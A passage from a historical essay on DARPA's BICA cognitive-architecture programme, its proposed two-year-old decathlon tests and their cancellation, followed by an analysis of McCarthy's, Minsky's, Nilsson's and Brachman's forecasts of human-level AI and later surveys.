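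The design phase began in October 2005. Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007) reports eight research teams, with members from universities such as MIT, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon and from a few companies. The Maryland team wanted an agent with many of a child's abilities, so they gave it little initial knowledge. Goertzel's company had also applied, but Goertzel (2005) told a mailing list that DARPA had rejected it without explanation.

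O'Reilly's group had spent fifteen years building computer models of three parts of the brain. Its model of the posterior cortex could recognise 100 everyday objects at various sizes and angles. Its model of the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events, could perform several kinds of memory test. Its model of the prefrontal cortex could sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. Under BICA, the group began combining the three models into one agent.

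### From a rat's map to a program's memory

The team at George Mason University made more unusual use of a finding about the hippocampus. In 1971 John O'Keefe and a colleague reported cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire only when the rat is in a particular place. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel later argued that such cells form a cognitive map. In a simple theory of how the map could work, each cell excites the cells for nearby places and inhibits the others, so activity settles into a single cluster that marks the rat's position. As the rat walks, the cluster moves across the map.

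DeJong, Samsonovich and Ascoli (2008), in *An Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture*, kept the map but used it to represent meanings instead of places. Their program stores its knowledge as schemas, which are templates for things, relations or rules, such as yielding to the car on the right. To use a schema, the program copies it into working memory. It groups these copies into mental states, each belonging to a particular self at a particular time, such as "I-Now" or "I-Next". When a state is no longer active, the program freezes it and keeps it as part of the memory of an episode.

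The map is an index to all this. Situations with related meanings lie close together on it, and the program learns which memory goes with which point by strengthening the links between things that are active together. The team's examples include an agent that drives a vehicle and offers rides to a character named Boss. Suppose the agent has taken Boss on a tour of the site, and he is now standing in the rain at the far end. The agent's I-Now contains Boss, the rain and the distance. On the map, this situation lies near others in which somebody had to get somewhere, so activity spreads to the memory of the tour. The agent uses that memory to construct an I-Next in which Boss is in the vehicle, and offers him a lift. Another map, which records whether things are good or bad, calming or exciting, helps it choose between such plans.

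DeJong and colleagues built a prototype of the core components. The idea of a map of meanings was speculative in 2006, since the rat experiments concerned places. It gained some support in 2016, when Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues at Oxford scanned the brains of people thinking about drawings of birds whose necks and legs varied in length, and found a pattern of activity like the one the brain uses for navigation.

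The rest of the design owes less to biology. DeJong and colleagues explain that a computer scientist can think of a schema as a class of objects, a standard programming device. A hand-written "driving engine" enforces the rules. George Mason University's *BICA Project* describes how the team matched each component with a brain structure so that somebody could in principle work out the details down to the neurons, although naming a component after a brain region does not make it work like that region.

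### Tests for an artificial two-year-old

Shane Mueller, a psychologist at the research company Klein Associates, and several colleagues designed tests for the finished architectures. In *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?*, Mueller treats the Turing test as one version of a more general test, in which examiners can vary the tasks, the person the machine has to match, and how closely it has to match that person. Turing had chosen conversation with an adult, whereas Mueller and his colleagues chose the behaviour of a typical two-year-old in a physical or simulated world.

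That is easier than conversing like an adult but still demanding, since a typical two-year-old can name pictures, put two or three words together, build a tower, walk down stairs and find a hidden toy. Mueller expected the agent to have a robot's body or a realistic simulated one, with arms and graspers, and to learn its skills instead of getting them from programmers.

The suite had three parts. The challenge scenarios were complex problems that no small, specialised program could solve, so a team would have to build one coherent system. They drew on many abilities at once, such as planning an efficient route between several points in a room. The cognitive decathlon tested those abilities separately. The biovalidity assessment compared a system's workings with the brain's, to check that a team had not simply attached the names of brain regions to standard AI methods.

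The decathlon had 23 tasks in six groups: vision, search and navigation, use of the hands, memory, language, and simple movements of the eyes and arms. In one of the memory tasks, the agent first examines some objects in a small room. It then moves to another room and sees a series of arrangements of those objects, perhaps a red cube on a blue box. After a short break it sees more arrangements, and the examiner asks each time, "Did you see this here before?" The agent has already seen every object, so recognizing the objects is not enough. It should say yes only if it saw them in that arrangement in that room.

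A correct yes is a hit, and a yes to a new arrangement is a false alarm. When people study the arrangements for longer, they have more hits and fewer false alarms, which psychologists call the mirror effect. The table gives invented results for a group of people and two agents.

| Invented figures, per cent | Hits, short study | False alarms, short study | Hits, long study | False alarms, long study |
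|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65 | 30 | 80 | 15 |
| Forgetful agent | 55 | 40 | 70 | 25 |
| Recording agent | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Mueller planned to require only competence at first, meaning results at least as good as the human target's. By that standard, the recording agent passes and the forgetful agent fails. Later, he also wanted agents to reproduce the main patterns in human performance. The recording agent would then fail, because extra study makes no difference to its results, while the forgetful agent shows the mirror effect.

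Mueller gave two reasons for failing a machine that has a perfect memory. Human weaknesses are useful in some machines, such as a simulated enemy for training soldiers, and an agent's mistakes can show whether it works as the brain does. The first reason is convincing, but the second is less so, because different mechanisms can produce the same results. In one navigation task, for example, the agent has to visit several lights by a short route. People's routes are typically only about 5 per cent longer than the shortest possible, and the time they need grows in proportion to the number of places. Mueller took this as evidence that people do not search through possible routes as traditional AI programs do. But programmers already had approximate methods that found equally good routes quickly without imitating the human visual system. The decathlon therefore could not replace the biovalidity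 assessment.

In *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, Simpson and Twardy looked for gaps in the decathlon by comparing it with the widely used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory divides human intelligence into about ten broad abilities, such as short-term memory, visual processing and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. By their count, only two of the 23 tasks involved fluid intelligence, and none tested reading or arithmetic. The shortage of fluid intelligence tasks matters more than the lack of reading tasks, because two-year-olds aren't expected to read and DARPA wanted systems that could handle unforeseen situations.

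Simpson and Twardy also warned that understanding the instructions might be harder than doing the task. For agents without language, they suggested borrowing an experiment on scrub-jays, birds that hide food and come back for it. The agent would watch other agents hide things and later have to show where each agent had hidden them.

### Why nobody built the designs

Coughlin (2007), in *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind*, reported in March that DARPA had ended the programme. DARPA had set aside about $9.5 million for the designs. Building and testing them would have taken another five years and $50 million to $100 million. Gunning confirmed by e-mail that "DARPA has decided to not pursue BICA phase 2", but DARPA refused requests to interview him. A spokeswoman cited "changing priorities" but gave no fuller reason, saying only that the agency reviewed its programmes every eighteen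 months in light of its resources and their technical progress.

The researchers could only guess why DARPA had ended the project. Mark Gluck of Rutgers said, "All we know is it's dead." O'Reilly called the decision devastating, though he conceded that progress would have been hard to measure. The blog post *DARPA Ends Brain Reverse Engineering Project* (2007) mentions speculation that the next phase was too ambitious. Others suspected that DARPA was moving money from basic research to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but an analyst Coughlin consulted had seen no convincing data either way.

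According to the Department of Defense, Congress cut $35 million from DARPA's cognitive computing project for fiscal year 2006 and about $41 million from the wider programme the next year. But the budget line that paid for BICA grew from $22.3 million in 2006 to $33.1 million in 2007, and the Department planned to spend $36.6 million in 2008, so DARPA still had money for research of this general kind. It seems to have preferred the other programmes on the same line, which fits the spokeswoman's explanation, but the budget documents do not show why.

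DARPA cancelled the program before anyone could run the tests. Mueller later added many of the decathlon's tasks to PEBL, free software for psychology experiments, so that researchers could at least give them to people (Mueller 2010).

### Transfer as a measure of generality

One programme that survived on BICA's budget line dealt with transfer learning. DARPA defined transfer in 2005 as a system's ability to recognise and apply what it has learned in earlier tasks to new ones. Testing for transfer was a second attempt to measure generality, and it needed no list of human abilities. One copy of a program learns task A and then task B, while another starts directly on B. If the first copy does better on B, or learns it faster, the difference measures what carried over from A. O'Reilly had similarly suggested, for BICA, training a program on one video game and grading it on another.

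RADAR never had to do an unfamiliar kind of job, which a test of transfer would have included. By February 2007 the Department of Defense reported that an agent had handled an unknown task in a field it had already learned about, but combining knowledge from several fields to solve a problem in another was still only planned.

Matthew Taylor and Peter Stone of the University of Texas got one of the clearest results of those years with a simulated soccer exercise in which some players try to keep the ball from others. Programs that had first practised with three players against two learned to play four against three more quickly, and they saved time overall even when the earlier practice was counted. But the researchers had told the programs how the two games corresponded, for instance which pass in the smaller game was like a pass to the extra teammate. DARPA's definition required programs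 to recognise what they could carry over from earlier tasks, as well as apply it.

### The 2008 symposium

BICA's researchers continued to meet under its name. In November 2008, Samsonovich and Mueller held an AAAI symposium on biologically inspired cognitive architectures in Arlington. In their *Preface* to the papers, they objected that engineers were automating human abilities one at a time, at great expense, and would never reach a general machine that way. They wanted to find the "critical mass" of intelligence, the minimum a machine would need to set its own learning goals and keep developing with less and less help. They proposed to measure success by how quickly the cost of each new ability fell.

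Samsonovich and Mueller's proposal resembles Nilsson's plan to educate a habile system, and it has the same gap. They could not specify the critical mass or the lessons that should follow it, and they left both to a panel, which was to consider a curriculum leading from a simple egg hunt to general human intelligence.

The symposium also brought AAAI's researchers together with the AGI movement, which had different origins, and some of the same people spoke at both groups' meetings in 2008. Samsonovich, DeJong and others had presented a tutoring system with a BICA design at the first AGI conference, in Memphis that March. Goertzel, one of that conference's organisers, contributed a paper with Hugo de Garis to the November symposium, three years after DARPA had turned his company down.

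Researchers working on these architectures still had different goals. *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures 2010*, the proceedings of a later meeting, includes work by people who wanted to understand the brain, others who wanted practical systems, and others who wanted general intelligence without closely imitating human behaviour. Only the first group would consider an agent with a perfect memory a failure.

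### Defining AGI by a list of abilities

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which takes a similar approach to the decathlon. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and also use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to decide what to test. Each of the ten abilities tested counts for 10 per cent of the score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 about 57 per cent.

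Both lists produce a profile of strengths and weaknesses. The new list includes reading and mathematics, which Simpson and Twardy had found missing from the decathlon, but leaves out physical skill, which accounted for seven of the decathlon's 23 tasks. It also gives no credit for making human mistakes. GPT-5 therefore gets credit for knowledge that no two-year-old has and loses no points for being unable to stack blocks.

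GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Because the total is an average, a system could keep that zero and still reach 90 per cent, although it would have to start every job afresh. Today's assistants compensate by keeping notes, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as hiding the weakness. Notes are a poor substitute for practice, since a person who has only read notes on riding a bicycle will still fall off, though an employer might reasonably not care as long as the notes work.

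A deeper problem is that the list was borrowed from human psychology. Psychologists identified these abilities by giving people many tests and finding which scores rise and fall together, but a machine's scores need not follow the same pattern. Simpson and Twardy cite a 960-line program, written by Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe in 2003, that got average human scores on several IQ tests but could answer only the kinds of question it was written for.

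## When these researchers expected human-level AI

Between 2003 and 2008, four critics, Minsky, McCarthy, Nilsson and Brachman, urged the field to return to its old goal of human-level AI, but they rarely said when anyone would reach it. They had no common test for it and did not agree on a date. When they did discuss timing, they gave a date, a range of years, or a forecast that depended on a change in research, or they declined to forecast, and McCarthy did three of these in two consecutive sentences.

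### McCarthy's "5 to 500 years"

McCarthy may once have been more hopeful. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy's Stanford laboratory set out in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, a claim that Open Philanthropy (2016) includes in a review of early forecasts. But Moravec arrived at the laboratory in 1971, so his account is not first-hand.

By 1973 McCarthy was refusing to give a date. That May, a few months after the Lighthill report, he wrote a memo about government support for AI, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973). He was sure that machines would eventually do any intellectual task that people can, because he took intelligence to be a mechanism and thought people could understand any mechanism and program it. But nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a project with a good chance of producing it by a given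 time. He compared the difficulty to that of designing the DNA for a new animal that would have chosen properties and breed true.

In 1974 McCarthy was more willing to make promises about computer vision than about human-level AI. He wrote that nobody could guarantee matching human sight, but engineers could probably develop vision good enough for some uses in factories, cars and weapons. A sponsor could reasonably set a deadline for that work because the main ideas already existed. Human-level AI, he explained, almost certainly needed conceptual breakthroughs, and until somebody made them, nobody could estimate what programs were left to write.

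McCarthy was using his well-known range by January 1987 at the latest. In *AI: The Second Wave* (1987), written answers for an interview, he says that when people ask how long human-level intelligence will take, he "can only say between 5 and 500 years". He adds that getting from Mendel to the genetic code took a hundred years. A biologist who read Mendel's paper in 1866 could have been certain that heredity had a mechanism, but could not have guessed that it lay in a molecule whose structure nobody would work out until 1953.

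In the same answers, McCarthy made several ordinary forecasts. He expected two technologies to become economically important in five to ten years: programs that classify cases, such as one that decides whether to approve a credit card charge, and industrial robots that could see. He doubted that anyone would have a robot servant at home within fifty years. So he did not object to forecasting in general, and he gave short, definite time frames when he thought known methods would be enough.

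In his Stanford lecture of March 2004, McCarthy's estimate for when human-level AI would arrive was "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He also rejected the idea, which he attributed to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that AI's performance doubles every two years as if by a law. If human-level AI still needs a new idea, trends in computer speed cannot show when someone will have it. McCarthy presented his own ideas but said they were most likely not enough.

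McCarthy discusses the timing most fully in his 2007 journal article, where he writes that a date "cannot be reliably predicted", gives a range of five to five hundred years, and says he would be inclined to bet on the twenty-first century. In 2006, when the veterans of the Dartmouth workshop were asked about the next fifty years, he called human-level AI likely but not assured by 2056. That is the closest any of the four researchers came to naming a year in this period.

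### Minsky, Nilsson and Brachman

The programmer Jocelyn Ireson-Paine quotes an interview in which Minsky said machines would take "between 100 and 500 years" to catch up with people. This second-hand quotation is probably too old to show what Minsky thought in 2003. He goes on to marvel at the idea of having a four-megabit chip in one's head, which suggests the interview dates from the 1980s.

In the 2000s Minsky gave conditions rather than dates. He told Discover that five good programmers could build his design in three to five years. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) classifies such plans separately from timelines. Minsky's estimate covered the time needed to program his architecture, but not the time needed to supply the everyday knowledge it required. At the Dartmouth anniversary in 2006 he said that significant progress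 would take a few bright researchers following their own good ideas, and complained that too many students went into business or law.

Nilsson's 2008 chart of AI's progress had question marks instead of a date for matching a ten-year-old. He gave estimates in about 2011, when the blogger Alexander Kruel sent AI researchers a list of questions. Nilsson first changed the question to fit his employment test, asking when machines would do around 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people. He gave a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2100. These answers don't show what he expected in 2005, when he proposed the test.

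Brachman did not give a year for human-level AI in his appeal to AAAI or in the computer hardware forecast he made with Lemnios. His many deadlines at DARPA were for contracts and yearly tests of learning.

### Urging work on a distant goal

These four researchers' calls for a return to human-level AI suggest that they thought it was far off. Someone who expects current research to produce human-level AI soon has no reason to ask for different research. The four thought that most of the field was working on something else, so they must have expected human-level AI to take a long time if the field did not change.

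Suppose a problem needs 2,000 years of one researcher's work, and 20 people are working on it. They will finish in a century, but 200 people would finish in ten years if they could divide the work without loss. A person who knew this could say both that the goal was a hundred years away and that far more people should start on it now.

The calculation is too simple for McCarthy's case, because ten times as many researchers do not have a fundamental idea ten times as fast. But someone is still more likely to have the idea if people are looking for it. His advice to study small, informative problems, such as the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, also makes more sense for a scientist who expects a long wait than for one who has five years to produce a working machine.

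These researchers also had a practical reason to avoid dates. Simon's forecasts had embarrassed the field for decades, and a sponsor who hears "within ten years" will expect results by then. In a 1973 memo, McCarthy warned that any government policy on AI would end in disappointment if it ignored the actual state of the science. That warning did not make it easier to raise money, which is some reason to believe he meant it.

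### The poll at AI@50

Dartmouth College marked the workshop's anniversary with a conference called AI@50, from 13 to 15 July 2006. The organisers used wireless voting devices to poll the audience on 39 multiple-choice questions. They did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained them and printed in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* the answers to three questions from the first day. In one of these questions, the organisers asked when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", which echoes the wording of the 1955 proposal.

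| Earliest date chosen | Share of voters | Number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 5% | 6 |
| 11 to 25 years | 2% | 3 |
| 26 to 50 years | 11% | 14 |
| More than 50 years | 41% | 50 |
| Never | 41% | 50 |
| All voters | 100% | 123 |

A hundred of the 123 voters therefore did not expect it by 2056. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* gives the same 41 per cent for each of the last two answers, but describes a poll of seven questions and omits the word "earliest" from this question. Müller took part in the vote and got the figures from its organisers, so his version is probably right. That wording makes the result more striking, since people asked for the earliest possible date should give more optimistic answers.

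The conference attracted a few theoreticians and many prominent AI researchers, including five members of the 1956 workshop. DARPA also paid for several dozen graduate and postdoctoral students to attend. AI Impacts cites a warning from Luke Muehlhauser, who has studied AI forecasts, that many of the voters were probably students and not experts.

Even if 40 of the voters were students and all of them chose "more than 50 years" or "never", 60 of the other 83 voters (72 per cent) would also have chosen one of those answers. The other voters would lack a pessimistic majority only if at least 77 students had voted that way.

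Muehlhauser's other warning, that "every other aspect of human intelligence" might include consciousness, is more serious. A voter who thought that machines would do all human work by 2040 without feeling anything could honestly have chosen "never". The votes on the other two published questions support this warning. One question asked when people would understand the basic steps of human thought well enough to simulate it on a machine. Of 89 voters, 44 said within fifty years or already, and 19 said never. The other asked the same about how the brain organises its control, and of 110 voters, 51 said within fifty years and 15 said never. The audience was clearly less pessimistic about simulating thought than about simulating "every aspect" of intelligence, though part of the gap could come from different people voting each time, or from voters who thought that building the machine would take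 much longer than understanding the brain.

In their own survey in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is close to Nilsson's test. Only 4 per cent of the 170 respondents said that the chance of such a machine would never reach 50 per cent. The median estimate for when it would was 2040. The respondents were different people, and 72 of them were surveyed at AGI conferences and had chosen the subject because they believed in it. But even among the most-cited AI researchers, the median estimate was 2050.

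The audience poll shows only how the people in the room reacted to one sentence, not what the field thought, because the audience was not chosen as a sample of the field. The poll also did not record how sure voters were. A voter who saw a 40 per cent chance of success by 2056 and one who saw a 1 per cent chance would both have pressed "more than 50 years".

Subject to those limits, McCarthy was among the more optimistic people there, since at most 23 voters shared his view that human-level AI was likely by 2056. The other veterans of 1956 were also divided. Oliver Selfridge expected computers to plan better and take feelings into account by 2056, but not to reach human level. Trenchard More thought it very unlikely that machines would ever match human imagination, while Ray Solomonoff thought that really smart machines were not far off and that the danger was political.

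Judging by his later estimates, Nilsson's expectations were similar to those of other leading researchers. He gave 2030, 2050 and 2100 as the dates for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level AI. The 29 most-cited researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey gave median estimates of 2024, 2050 and 2070. Minsky's earlier range was more pessimistic than either. Unusual confidence about the date therefore does not explain why these researchers wanted to return to the goal of human-level AI.

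### How little a hundredfold range rules out

McCarthy's 1987 estimate for when human-level AI would arrive ran from 1992 to 2487. Since nobody built it before 1992, the estimate can only be proved wrong if nobody has built it by 2487. He moved both dates later whenever he repeated the estimate, so his 2007 version runs from 2012 to 2507.

The range also leaves open most of what a listener wants to know. Assume that human-level AI is certain to arrive between 5 and 500 years after the forecast. One way to spread the chances is to treat every year as equally likely, so that the probability of arrival within t years is

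P(t) = (t − 5) / 495.

Another is to treat every doubling of the wait as equally likely, so that 5 to 10 years has the same chance as 50 to 100. Then

P(t) = ln(t / 5) / ln(100).

The results differ greatly, though both are faithful to McCarthy's words.

| Forecast made in | Arrival by | Years are equally likely | Doublings are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 2026 | 7% | 45% |
| 2006 | 2056 | 9% | 50% |
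| 2007 | 2100 | 18% | 63% |

McCarthy never explained how he spread his confidence over the range, but his other remarks fit the last column much better. He was inclined to bet on the twenty-first century, and he would not have been if he thought the chance was only 18 per cent. On the doubling reading, the middle of the range is fifty years, which matches his view in 2006 that fifty years would likely be enough. His two remarks about particular dates are therefore more informative than the phrase people remember, and easier to refute.

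The range does exclude "never", which was not a trivial commitment when 50 of the 123 voters at AI@50 chose that answer. It was also a sound warning to sponsors against planning around any date. But a sponsor would have learned almost nothing from it about whether to prepare for human-level AI in his own lifetime.

### The forecasts in December 2026

Whether a forecast has come true depends on how the forecaster defined human-level AI. McCarthy's definition required success in situations where nobody has listed the relevant facts, and Nilsson's required the ability to do human jobs. By either standard, machines have not yet reached human level, despite their results in mathematics and programming. The best agents still fail on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and many of the jobs Nilsson listed are physical.

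| Statement | Kind | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky, probably 1980s: 100 to 500 years | Range | Open; wrong if machines catch up with people before about the 2080s |
| McCarthy, 1973: nobody can plan for a specific time | Refusal | No date to score |
| McCarthy, 1987: 5 to 500 years | Range | Lower limit correct; upper limit open until 2487 |
| McCarthy, 2006: likely by 2056 | Date | Open |
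| McCarthy, 2007: inclined to bet on this century | Date | Open until the end of 2100 |
| Minsky, to Discover: five programmers, three to five years | Conditional | Untested, because nobody assembled the team |
| Nilsson, 2008: question marks | Refusal | No date to score |
| Nilsson, about 2011: even chance by 2050 of machines doing 80 per cent of jobs | Date with a probability | Not reached; still open |
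| Brachman | No forecast | No date to score |

None of the four has missed a date, mainly because they gave few dates and set them far ahead. McCarthy's 1987 forecast holds so far whether or not the language models of 2026 count as human-level AI. If they do, they arrived after 39 years, well inside his range, and if they don't, the range has another 461 years to run. Minsky's range is almost as wide, but it is much easier to refute because its lower limit is a century.

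Nilsson's probabilities have to be scored differently, because an event with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happens. If machines can do 80 per cent of jobs by 2030, which he thought unlikely, his forecast will not strictly have been wrong. Only many such forecasts could show whether events he gave a 10 per cent chance happened about a tenth of the time.

Some others at AI@50 were bolder. The six voters who chose "within 10 years" were wrong by 2016 on any reading of the question, and the three who chose 11 to 25 years have until 2031. Kurzweil told the conference that machines would be able to pass the Turing test within 25 years, and many people there disagreed. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute typed conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. If five minutes is long enough,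 Kurzweil's prediction came true six years early. The test would be harder if the judge had two hours and some knowledge of such models' weaknesses, and neither McCarthy nor Nilsson had the Turing test in mind as the standard.

The expected dates have moved much closer since then. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and an even chance by 2047. "Q3.5 Timelines Update", by the forecasting group AI Futures Project (November 2026), gives a chance of between 35 and 65 per cent, depending on the author, that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

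If the group is right, Minsky's lower limit was about sixty years too late, and McCarthy will have won his bet with more than seventy years left. But the group's main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company, and it shortened its forecasts sharply in a single update. Before that update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that AI could replace the best researchers before 2029. Because the forecasts changed so quickly on one kind of evidence, they could lengthen again. Still, readers can check them in a little over a year, which makes them much easier to test than anything McCarthy said.
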